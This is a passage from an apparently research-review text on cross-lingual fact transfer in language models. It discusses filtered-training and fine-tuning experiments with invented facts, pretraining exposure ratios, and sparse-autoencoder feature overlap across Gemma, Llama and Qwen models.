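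The 26.0% is the score on all 500 facts for the English-only model, which was trained on no Persian text. The researchers treat it as an empirical floor because it is higher than the 20% expected from random choice. The filtered model's 24.4% is close to this floor, as expected if removing the sentences worked. The 39.9% is better compared with the English-only model's 27.5%, since both cover only the facts each model knew in English. The difference of about 12 points corresponds to roughly 32 facts.

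The difference is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but some facts may be easier to guess in both languages. The researchers argue against this explanation because the English-only model showed almost no such gap. This argument is weak because that model could barely process Persian and could not have used most clues in the questions. The Persian-only model had a 6-point gap (39.0% compared with 33.0%), which could come from differences in difficulty or from transfer in the other direction. A model trained only on the filtered Persian text would be a better control, but the study does not include one.

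The filtering also shows how hard it is to keep a fact out of training text. Removing every sentence that named both the subject and the answer left non-transfer accuracy at 30.1%, probably because the model could connect a name in one sentence with an answer in the next. Accuracy fell to floor level only when the researchers removed every mention of the subject. The absence of a Wikipedia article is a much weaker safeguard than either kind of filtering.

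Transfer depended heavily on how often English text mentioned the subject. It was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Facts about Persian subjects transferred only 25.0% of the time, but that is six of just 24 facts that the model answered correctly in English. Even for subjects with at least a million English mentions, transfer was 51% in the filtered model, compared with 82% for the model trained on all the Persian text.

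These rates may be lower than in ordinary training, because the filtered model had to recognize names it had never seen in Persian script. To test this, the researchers added neutral sentences to the training data that contained the names but revealed none of the facts, and transfer fell to 35.6%. But when they phrased the test as questions instead of statements, the model trained with these sentences did slightly better than the one trained without them, so the effect of seeing the names is unclear.

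### Rare facts in OLMo-7B

Another approach is to count how often each fact appears in unmodified training text. Liu and colleagues did this for OLMo-7B and concluded that frequency explained most of what the model recalled, with some transfer from English for rare facts. For each language, they found the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. That threshold correctly classified 84% of the facts in Greek but only 60% in Spanish. The four languages where it worked worst (Spanish, Catalan, French and Turkish) all use the Latin alphabet, which suggests that transfer through similar words weakens the link between frequency and recall.

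The model answered many facts correctly even though they fell below the threshold. This happened for 209 of the 1,197 facts in Arabic, 384 in Catalan and only 7 in English. Many were easy to guess, but names also mattered. In languages with non-Latin scripts, these correct answers included facts about musical instruments and manufacturers. In Latin-script languages, they covered more types of fact, such as a person's citizenship.

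The Spanish results are more convincing than the Arabic ones because the Spanish threshold was so low. The model answered 169 facts correctly in Spanish although, for each, fewer than 12 documents contained both names. Liu and colleagues searched for the names in training text of every language, so if a well-known fact had the same names in Spanish and English, English documents would have raised its count. Most of these 169 facts therefore probably involve at least one name that differs between the languages, though perhaps by only a letter or two.

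Transfer seems to begin early. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model reached more than 60% accuracy on the surprising successes within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps. But for many rare facts that the model kept getting wrong, its internal activity also grew more similar to its activity for the English versions. Similar representations may help with transfer, but they don't guarantee that the model can recall the fact.

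### English pivots and shared names

The Persian experiment is strong evidence against wholly separate copies of concepts for each language, because the researchers controlled the Persian text. Like other tests of transfer, it can't show whether the model shares concepts across languages or routes them through English.

Pairs of languages that don't include English are more useful for checking whether a model pivots through English. In an additional test, Piratla and colleagues found that GPT-5's overall success was 46.6% between Hebrew and Indonesian, and 38.5% when facts from those two languages were asked about in English or Chinese. If the model pivoted through English, it should find answering in English easier. But the second figure combines English with Chinese, and the benchmark has only 60 questions from Hebrew and Indonesian articles, so the difference could be chance. Even a clear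 result would not rule out a pivot, since a model can convert both Hebrew and Indonesian into English internally.

Shared names are also difficult to exclude as an explanation. Persian and English share no letters, so the model could not have matched identical strings, but it could have learned which Persian letters correspond to which English sounds, recognized an unfamiliar Persian spelling of "Einstein" and recalled the English association. Facts about subjects whose names are unrelated in the two languages would make a better test. Outsiders can choose such names when testing a closed model, but they can be sure it learned a fact in only one language only if they invent the fact and teach it through fine-tuning.

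## Teaching a closed model a fact in one language

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Some developers of closed models let customers upload examples, then run the training themselves without revealing the weights. This lets outsiders teach the model an invented fact in one language and ask about it in another.

Because the researchers invent the fact, the model can't have already learned it in the second language. They can check this by asking the model about the fact before training, and they know how often the model sees it during training. Unlike the removal of facts in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, this method requires no control of the original training text.

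### One hundred facts about the future

In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, and to Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions with short answers about an imaginary future. One question is how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". They then used Google Translate to translate the questions and answers into 16 other languages.

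Ten of the 17 languages are "high-resource", meaning that each makes up at least 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. These are English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Korean, Swedish and Danish. The low-resource languages are Tamil, Mongolian, Welsh, Swahili, Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic.

Before training, neither model answered more than 2% of the questions correctly in any language. Wang and colleagues then trained a separate version of each model in each language for 12 passes (epochs) through the 100 pairs. They asked each version about the facts in all 17 languages, paraphrasing the questions so that it couldn't succeed by repeating memorized text. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

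The models learned more slowly in low-resource languages, even when the questions were in the training language. GPT-4o-mini reached about 80% accuracy after three epochs in high-resource languages and eventually passed 90%. In low-resource languages, it took eight epochs to reach 80% and then improved little.

After training in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. The test had only 100 questions, so from sampling error alone, the true Zulu figure could be between about 12% and 28%. Wang and colleagues chart the results for every pair of languages, but in the text they give figures for this test only in English and Zulu. They cite Zulu as a striking example, so the model probably scored higher in most of the other languages.

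The paper's text describes only the general pattern for French and Chinese. Accuracy dropped significantly when the questions were not in English, but facts transferred more easily to high-resource languages, including French and Chinese, than to low-resource ones. Transfer was also easier among the closely related languages Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern.

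### Facts supplied in the prompt

A wrong answer in Zulu could mean that the model misunderstood the question, couldn't express the answer, or couldn't retrieve a fact it had learned in English. To help tell these apart, Wang and colleagues repeated the test without training, putting the invented facts in the prompt in one language and asking about them in another so that the model didn't have to recall them. As when *ECLeKTic* supplied the source article, a correct answer shows that the model can handle both languages, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning points to difficulty retrieving the stored fact.

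For a model trained in English and questioned in Zulu, we can estimate the share of stored facts that it reaches:

share reached = Zulu accuracy after English training / (English accuracy × Zulu accuracy when the fact is available)

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was higher with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's reasoning, but the absence of any need for recall seems explanation enough. Their text doesn't quote the prompt result for Zulu, so the last term has to come from their other figures for GPT-4o-mini:

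| Test of GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, asked in Zulu before training | 0% |
| Invented facts, asked in Zulu after English training | 19% |
| Invented facts, low-resource languages, after training in the language of the question | About 80% |
| Common-sense questions in Zulu, with no training | 84% |

The model learned 97% of the facts in English. If it can use an available fact in Zulu 80% of the time, then reaching all of those facts would let it answer about 78% of the Zulu questions correctly (0.97 × 0.80). It answered 19% correctly, so it reached about a quarter of the facts it had learned (19/78). Of the 78-point gap between its English and Zulu scores, difficulty with Zulu accounts for about 19 points and failure to reach the fact for about 59. Replacing the 80% with the common-sense figure of 84% changes the result very little.

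These substitutes probably overstate GPT-4o-mini's ability in Zulu. The common-sense questions are very easy (such as what bees produce), and training in Zulu gives the model the Zulu wording of each answer. Translating a new answer such as "peer-to-peer networks" would be harder. But the judge was told to compare meanings, so it may have accepted answers in English, which would have made the ability to write Zulu less important.

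Twelve epochs of training in English may also have made the model worse at Zulu. To detect this, researchers would need to put facts the fine-tuned model had not learned in its prompt. Testing the original model this way can't detect such a change, because it had not been fine-tuned.

GPT-4o-mini answered every common-sense question correctly in French and Chinese, so any large drop in those languages would be hard to attribute to poor basic comprehension. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 54% of the same questions correctly in Zulu, so poor comprehension could explain much more of its failure in that language.

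A model that fails to recall a fact when asked directly may still recall it when prompted differently. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting models to explore a question through other languages improved transfer on *ECLeKTic* in every model tested. It also helped with facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question. Models therefore sometimes fail to recall facts they could have learned in the language of the question, so a failure in Zulu may not be entirely due to the change of language.

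### Guesses that look like transfer

The 19% may overstate how many facts GPT-4o-mini transferred to Zulu. In the published list of questions, 24 of the 100 answers are years, and nine of those are 2040. A model that had only learned to answer "2040" when asked for a year would score 9% in every language without transferring any facts.

Training can also teach a model to commit to an answer. Before training, GPT-4o-mini scored 0% in English, although the correct answers include "solar" for the main energy source in 2040 and "English" for the global language in 2030. A model that guessed would probably have got some of these right. The untrained model may have hedged, or given longer answers that the judge rejected. If so, 0% is too low a baseline for the trained model, which learned over 1,200 training steps to answer in one or two words.

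Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven models on Arabic and tested their reading comprehension in other languages. Initially weak models improved greatly in every language, whether or not it was related to Arabic. Being allowed to reason before answering helped these models as much as fine-tuning did. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning taught the format of the task, and they see no sign that knowledge crossed between languages.

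*How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* describes a "priming" effect, in which a model that has learned a new fact wrongly applies it in unrelated contexts.

Researchers could measure all these effects with the earlier check for response bias, using questions about the same imaginary future whose answers they had not taught the model. If a model trained in English gave the designated answer to 10% of these questions in Zulu, a score of 19% on the taught facts would represent much less transfer than it appears to. Wang and colleagues don't report such a control. Guessing can't explain the 97% score in English and is a poor explanation for high scores in other languages, but it could account for much of a low score.

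### Two languages with different answers

Wang and colleagues also taught the models conflicting facts. In the English training examples, people in 2048 track their health with genetic analytics, while in the Tamil examples they use wearable health monitors. They then asked about the same facts in other languages to see which version the models gave. The researchers paired each of the ten high-resource languages with each of the seven low-resource ones, making 70 conflicts.

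In the conflict between English and Turkmen, 90% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions in Danish matched the English version. The average across all question languages was 70.2%. The answers also favored the high-resource language across the 70 conflicts as a whole.

The Danish result is strong evidence against wholly separate copies, since the model had seen the invented facts only in English and Turkmen. If the 90% is a share of all answers, including those that matched neither version, the model could give nearly all the English facts in Danish, far more than the 19% for GPT-4o-mini in Zulu. However, Danish is related to English and shares many words with it.

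The preference for English is harder to interpret. If all languages drew on one store of facts, we would expect the model to favor the same version to roughly the same degree whatever the language of the question. The difference between Danish and the average suggests that the language of the question mattered. But the average appears to include questions in English and Turkmen, and a model with a single store could still use the language of the question as a cue to which version the user wants. Similar percentages in several unrelated languages would be better evidence for one store than a high percentage in one language.

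An English pivot predicts that the model will favor English over Turkmen, because conversion can degrade only the Turkmen version. It explains less about the other conflicts. English was involved in only seven of the 70, so the general preference for high-resource languages can't just be a preference for English. The pivot could still explain that preference if the model converts Japanese into English better than it converts Turkmen.

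The simplest explanation is that the model learned the high-resource version better. Even without a conflict, it learned more slowly in low-resource languages and ended with lower accuracy. If the model tends to give the answer it learned better, it will favor the English version over the Turkmen one on almost any account in which facts pass between languages. To rule this out, researchers would have to train the model until it knew both versions equally well, each in its own language.

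The model showed a similar preference when the conflicting facts were in the prompt. *Faux Polyglot*, by Sharma, Murray and Xiao, reports a related bias in models that answer from retrieved documents. The models favored documents in the language of the question and, when there were none, documents in high-resource languages. Because such a preference can appear when the model doesn't have to store the facts, it can't show how the model stores them.

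The wording of the answers may also have contributed. GPT-4o wrote the original answers and then the conflicting ones, which are often longer. For example, "AI algorithms" becomes "smart traffic management system". In the published example, English has the original answer and Tamil the conflicting one. The total number of requests that Wang and colleagues report is too small to include a second set of conflict tests with the answers swapped. If the high-resource language always had the original answer, some of its advantage could come from the answer instead of the language.

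### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Anthropic's claim concerns features that form largely during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main collection of text. Fine-tuning may store facts differently. The fine-tuning here repeated each invented fact to GPT-4o-mini 12 times in quick succession, with the same wording and little else in between. In pretraining data, a fact usually appears in scattered documents with varied wording.

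This kind of fine-tuning can quickly override a model's usual answers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on false answers to 50 common-sense questions, for example that freezing water turns into steam. After a single epoch, its accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to about 40% in English, and from 84% to about 5% in Turkmen. Facts learned by overriding a model's earlier answers may not use the same internal connections as facts learned gradually.

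Facts added to an already trained model can also be fragile within one language. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* reports that models can retrieve such facts one at a time but have difficulty combining them in reasoning. A failure in Zulu might come from the same fragility. But GPT-4o-mini answered paraphrased English questions almost perfectly, so it could still recall its new facts after at least some changes of wording.

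This objection would be more serious if facts learned in pretraining transferred well. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that they did not, at least in the models they trained. They scattered texts about 2,048 invented facts through the pretraining data of new bilingual models. One fact was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination, and the researchers fitted this equation to the results of multiple-choice tests:

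accuracy in English = a + b₁ × (English exposures) + b₂ × (exposures in the other language)

The ratio b₂/b₁ is the value of an exposure in the other language relative to one in English. A ratio of 100% would mean the language made no difference, and 0% would mean nothing transferred. Gaber and colleagues averaged the ratios for the two directions.

For English and Arabic, the result was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, so more than 100 exposures in one language were needed to match one in the other. For English and Russian, it was 1.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. Weak transfer is therefore not limited to fine-tuning, and transfer is somewhat stronger in larger models, which is consistent with Anthropic's comparison of two models.

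These percentages can't be compared directly with the 19% for Zulu, because they measure the value of an exposure, while Wang and colleagues measured the share of questions answered correctly. The models were also small by commercial standards, and a closed model trained on far more text may connect its languages better. Fine-tuning has the advantage of testing whatever connections the finished model has. When a fact is scattered through pretraining, the model sees some mentions of it before those connections have formed.

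The timing of those connections may matter in itself. For *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), researchers trained many models on synthetic facts in synthetic languages. The models recalled the facts essentially perfectly in the language they learned them in, but their accuracy in another language ranged from 40% to 100%. This cross-language accuracy was high if and only if the model had developed unified representations early in training.

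### The provider's training method

OpenAI's interface let Wang and colleagues choose the number of epochs, the number of examples per training step (they used one) and a multiplier for step size (1.8). The interface doesn't show which weights change. If the service adjusts only a small added component, the new facts may be stored in a different place from the model's older knowledge. OpenAI could also mix in other data or change its method without outsiders noticing.

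In the Llama experiment, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Facts again transferred more easily to high-resource languages, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on a method unique to OpenAI, though the exact percentages might. Comparing percentages between closed models from different developers would mix differences in the models with differences in the training services.

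With Llama, researchers can also compare transfer with what happens inside the model. The version of the study that Wang and colleagues published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025 adds an analysis of neurons linked to particular languages. According to a summary from Peking University, the corresponding author's institution (*Assistant Professor Zhaoya Gong Publishes in PNAS*, 2025), new knowledge passes more easily between languages that share more neurons. The shared-concept account predicts this result. But related languages probably share both neurons and vocabulary, so the correlation doesn't show that the shared neurons carry the facts.

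### Shared words and numbers

Easy transfer among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese is weak evidence of shared concepts, because similar spelling could also explain it. For example, "genetic" is "genética" in both Spanish and Portuguese. Avoiding uncommon names removed one kind of shared spelling, but the answers still include "3D printing" and "drones", which many languages borrow.

The years in the questions are a less obvious problem, because translators normally leave them unchanged. Every question in the published list mentions a year, except those that ask for one. Only three questions mention 2048, so a model that recognized "2048" in a Zulu question could narrow the possible answers to genetic analytics, lab-grown meat and community farming. It would then need to understand very little of the question to choose among them.

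Gaber and colleagues show how much shared tokens can matter. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each word fragment had a different token in each copy. The value of an exposure in the other copy was −2.6%, effectively zero, so facts did not transfer between the copies. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. When the researchers made matching tokens in the two copies share 20% of their embeddings, the value rose to 8.6%, and with 50% shared it rose to 82.7%.

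When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could then change freely, the value was 78.6%, and the embeddings drifted apart during training. Real languages may behave differently from these copies because they share names, numbers and loanwords, which could help a model connect them. But the experiment suggests that a model can fail to connect two languages even with identical structure, and that good transfer between related languages may depend heavily on shared tokens. Transfer from English to Chinese is therefore the more useful test of shared concepts, particularly for facts without years or borrowed words.

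### Other attempts to teach facts

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues ran an earlier test on open models in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned the models in English on Wikipedia text about Harry Potter and on facts about 200 invented authors, then asked questions in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. The models did best in English both before and after training, a gap the researchers call a "crosslingual knowledge barrier".

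The invented authors are the cleaner test, since a model's training data could have covered Harry Potter in any of the five languages. But Chua and colleagues scored answers about the invented authors by word overlap with the correct answer in English, because the fine-tuned models tended to reply in English. A correct answer in French would have scored poorly, so this measure could make the barrier look larger than it was.

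They also fine-tuned models on general Wikipedia text, with passages translated at random into the five languages. Keyword searches suggested that the text contained no Harry Potter characters or spells. These models still did better on the Harry Potter quiz than models trained on the English text, even in languages absent from the training, such as Chinese and Bengali. Part of the barrier therefore seems to be that models have trouble using facts they already have.

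To test GPT-4 without fine-tuning it, Chua and colleagues translated the question and options of each MMLU item into a random mix of the five languages. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. Five worked examples in the same mixed format raised it to 77.7%, so unfamiliarity with the format probably caused much of the drop. The models also chose an option less often when it was in a different language from the rest, whether it was right or wrong.

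Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested transfer into English by giving models questions about Chinese, Korean and Arabic culture, both in the original language and in English translation. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.6% in Korean and 62.1% in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% in Korean and 67.6% in English. Both models also did better in the original language on the Chinese and Arabic questions. If the models stored all their facts in an English form, the English questions should have been at least as easy, although machine translation may have made some of those questions unclear.

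Kang and Kim then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 65.5% to 65.3% in Korean and from 62.8% to 62.9% in English. This is weak evidence for or against transfer, because the statements were not directly related to the test questions and the model had no gain in Korean to carry over. When they put "Let's think in Korean" before each statement, the English score rose to 64.5%, only about 23 more correct answers out of 1,345.

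No study seems to have taught invented facts to a closed model newer than GPT-4o-mini and tested them across languages. Later studies have fine-tuned models on other tasks. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini to predict how people rate words on qualities such as their connection to each sense, with separate versions for English and Dutch. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on English ratings of how familiar words are did progressively worse in Spanish, German and Dutch. A model can learn to rate words without storing any new fact about the world, so these studies don't replace a repeat of Wang and colleagues' experiment on a current model.

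## Whether feature overlap grows with size in open models

Anthropic based its claim about size on two closed models, so outsiders can't check it directly. The nearest substitute is a family of open models such as Google's Gemma 3, which comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google has also released feature dictionaries for each size. The dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, which reproduce a model's activity one layer at a time, whereas Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder spans all the layers.

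### One language in two scripts

The closest outside check uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one to the other letter by letter without changing a word, but Gemma divides the two versions into different tokens. For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) prepared 30 sets of short sentences, each set containing an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne measured feature overlap at three or four layers of each Gemma 3 model, counting only features active on the last token. The last three rows of the table average the figures for the two scripts.

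| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

For identical sentences, overlap rose with every increase in model size, while the baseline for unrelated sentences halved. The difference between the two grew from 0.08 to 0.44, and more than half of this growth came from the drop in the baseline.

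Lower overlap between unrelated sentences doesn't necessarily mean more sharing across languages. In the smallest model, unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script had an overlap of about 0.48, compared with 0.35 for unrelated English sentences. The model probably handles Serbian poorly, so many of its active features may indicate little more than that the text is Serbian. In English, the overlap between paraphrases was 0.28 higher than between unrelated sentences in both the smallest and the largest model. Part of the trend in Serbian may therefore come from larger models being better at Serbian.

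Overlap hardly changed with model size when the text was both paraphrased and put in a different script. Karne suggests that two effects cancel out: larger models recognize the same content across scripts more reliably, but they are also more sensitive to exact wording. The table supports this. Within one script, the overlap between an original and its paraphrase fell from 0.61 in the smallest model to 0.50 in the largest. Changing the script as well lowered the overlap by another 0.12 in the smallest model, but by only 0.03 in the largest.

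This shrinking penalty is the best evidence in the study that sharing grows with size. The values in the first two rows of the table did not move in the same direction, as they should have if the larger models' dictionaries simply produced higher or lower overlap on any pair of texts.

The study can't show whether the same is true between languages, because none of its 14 comparisons pairs a Serbian sentence with its English translation. The two versions of a Serbian sentence have the same words, grammar and word order, so a model could learn which letters correspond and treat the rest as ordinary Serbian, without using the same feature for the Serbian and English words for "river". The sample is also small, so chance could explain a small step such as the one from 0.62 to 0.65, though it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.65.

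A follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), does compare languages, using 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. In Gemma-3-27B, English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap was highest, at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers.

The follow-up gives weaker evidence that overlap grows with model size. Karne repeated the measurements on the 1B and 12B models and found the same general pattern, with nearly identical baselines in all three sizes. In the first study, the baseline for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had fallen from 0.32 to 0.21 between 1B and 27B. The follow-up used longer sentences and a dictionary a quarter of the size, with only 10 to 20 features active at a time. Either difference could explain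 why the baseline did not fall with size in the follow-up, which suggests that much of the growth in overlap in the first study depended on its setup.

### Shared features under different training mixtures

Size is not the only property of a model that could affect sharing. Harrasse and colleagues varied the training text instead. Besides the model without English described earlier, they trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained the dictionaries on equal amounts of each language, and gave each feature a score based on the share of its activations in each one (p₁ to p₅):

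multilingual score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that is active only in French scores 0. A feature divided equally between French and German scores 0.43.

The average score was highest in the middle layers in every mixture, as it was in the model without English. But a feature that responded to commas would also score close to 1, so a high score doesn't show that a feature responds to the same content in each language.

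A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. When the researchers set these to zero and added the equivalent features for another language, the correct word in the new language became much more likely, but making it the model's top prediction usually required further changes. This fits Anthropic's finding that features become language-specific again near the output.

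Harrasse and colleagues also trained smaller, four-layer models, and all the layers in these had similar scores. They suggest that a model has to reach a minimum size before multilingual middle layers develop. But they trained the small models on simple stories instead of web text, so size, depth and training data all changed together. Even if size was the cause, this would be evidence for a threshold, not for sharing that keeps growing in larger models.

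In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Llama-3-8B was trained mainly on English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. They trained simple classifiers to recognize grammatical properties, such as plural or past tense, from activity in the middle layer. They then found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

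Up to half of these features were shared across languages, and the two models had similar overlap for most properties. One feature in Llama was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The sets of multilingual features for different grammatical properties overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so general-purpose features don't explain most of the sharing.

Brinkmann and colleagues also removed features to see whether the classifiers needed them. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features carried most of the information.

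The classifiers show where the models represent grammatical information, but they are not part of the models, and the models may not use the information in the same way. The researchers therefore changed some of the features while the models were translating, and were able to alter the grammar of the output. This is better evidence that the models use these features, but it concerns grammar, not the storage of facts.

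### Whether overlapping features do the same work

Overlap shows that the same features are active on two texts, but not that they have the same effect on the model's output. If they do, replacing a feature's activation on a French text with its activation on the Chinese version should change the output little.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this in five open models. They used school mathematics problems that each model could solve in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They took the features active in both of two languages, gave them the values from the other language, and measured how far the prediction of the next token changed. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

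disruption per shared feature = (change from swapping between languages − change from swapping within a language) / number of shared features

They also trained a second dictionary for each layer, designed to give similar features to the same problem in every language. The table compares it with an ordinary dictionary. The percentages are shares of the 128 features active at one time, and their ranges cover all the layers tested. A share of 50% corresponds to an overlap ratio of 0.33.

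| Model | Shared, ordinary dictionary | Shared, second dictionary | Layers where the second dictionary reduced disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |

Gemma's shared features were not especially interchangeable. With the ordinary dictionary, swapping them changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. The range was lower in Llama, at 9% to 18%, partly because it had only about seven shared features to swap. The disruption per feature was similar in the two models.

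Gemma also shared about 90% of its active features between unrelated problems. If we subtract that as a baseline, as Anthropic did with unrelated paragraphs, almost no evidence of shared meaning remains. The figure may come partly from the method, because Bogdanov and Huang trained the dictionaries on standardized activity but used unstandardized activity for the main swapping experiment. A few unusually large values could then have activated the same features regardless of the text.

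In Llama, the second dictionary increased sharing at most layers but often made the shared features less interchangeable. At layer 17, the proportion of shared features rose from 6% to 9%, and the disruption per feature more than tripled.

The study's only comparison of sizes within a model family is between the two Qwen models. At the deepest layer tested, the larger model shared 51% of its features, compared with 62% for the smaller one. But the larger model's shared features were more interchangeable, with an average disruption per feature of about 0.011 across the layers tested, versus 0.025 in the smaller model. Anthropic's claim is about the proportion of shared features, so this comparison doesn't support it, though it suggests that sharing may improve with size in a way that overlap doesn't measure.

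Many of the most consistently shared features responded to punctuation at the end of a sentence or to phrases that introduce an answer, rather than to concepts such as "river" or "large". Bogdanov and Huang measured sharing near the end of each solution, where the text has a similar form in every language, and included only problems that the model had solved in all six languages. Sharing may be lower when a problem is difficult for the model in one language.

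### Features that miss a language

Even a feature that responds to the same content in two languages may not do so in a third. In the follow-up study, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Automatically generated labels described each as responding to some kind of content, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne then checked whether the features were also active on the Serbian versions.

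At layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, these features missed 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, missed a Cyrillic sentence about a Polish skier. Meaning can't explain the difference between the scripts. Karne suggests the model has seen less Cyrillic Serbian, since Serbian accounts for well under 1% of web pages and an estimated 70% of its use is in Latin script.

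The comparison with English is less exact, because Karne chose features that were active on the English original. The labels are also only partly reliable. Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand and found the labeled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had responded to something else in the English and Russian versions. A miss also doesn't prove that the model lost the meaning, because a related feature may have been active instead.

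A model may also use information that its dictionary represents poorly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on a language. Qian and Scherrer chose passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the model's activity at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful prompt, one layer at a time.

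In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying activity at layer 16 was enough to switch the output to English. This worked equally well with activity from a different passage, so the switch did not depend on the passage's content. Content began to transfer one layer later. On a reading test, copying activity from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left accuracy near chance. The choice between other languages generally came later, around layer 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths. This fits Anthropic's description of English as the default output, but it doesn't show whether the content is in an English form.

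Qian and Scherrer then tried to use features to reproduce the switch to English. Copying the full activity put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English. Changing three to seven hand-checked language features left that share at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention.

The researchers found the opposite problem with closely related languages. Fifty features captured more than 90% of the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, but changing the selected features did not change the output language. The researchers intervened only at the last token, so the model may choose the output language using information at other positions. Still, a measure of feature overlap can miss an important signal, and a signal that features represent clearly may have no effect at the position where it was measured.

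### How the dictionary changes the measured overlap

The number of features researchers count in a model depends on how they build the dictionary and decide which features are active, because the model has no fixed number of features.

The first choice is the size of the dictionary, which can change the measured overlap even when the model stays the same. Suppose a sentence and its translation each activate 10 features and share 8 of them, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If a larger dictionary splits four of the shared features into separate versions for each language, only four are still shared and the overlap falls to 4/16, or 0.25. In Karne's follow-up on Gemma-3-27B, a dictionary 16 times larger lowered the overlap throughout, but the order of the comparisons stayed the same.

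The activation threshold also affects the measured overlap, because lowering it brings in weakly active features. Suppose two translations each activate 10 features strongly and share 5 of them, an overlap of 0.33. A lower threshold might add the same 10 general-purpose features to both sets, raising the overlap to 15/25, or 0.60. For two unrelated sentences that each activate 10 features strongly but share only one, the same change would raise the overlap from 0.05 to 0.38. The difference between translations and unrelated sentences, which is the evidence for shared meaning, would fall from 0.28 to 0.22, so subtracting the unrelated-sentence baseline doesn't remove the effect of the threshold.

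Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* shows this problem in a model built for more than 70 languages. The researchers classified about 76% of its features as universal, or active across many languages and scripts. But they had trained the dictionary to use 64 features per token, and it used about 140 in operation. They warn that some weakly active features may count as universal only for this reason.

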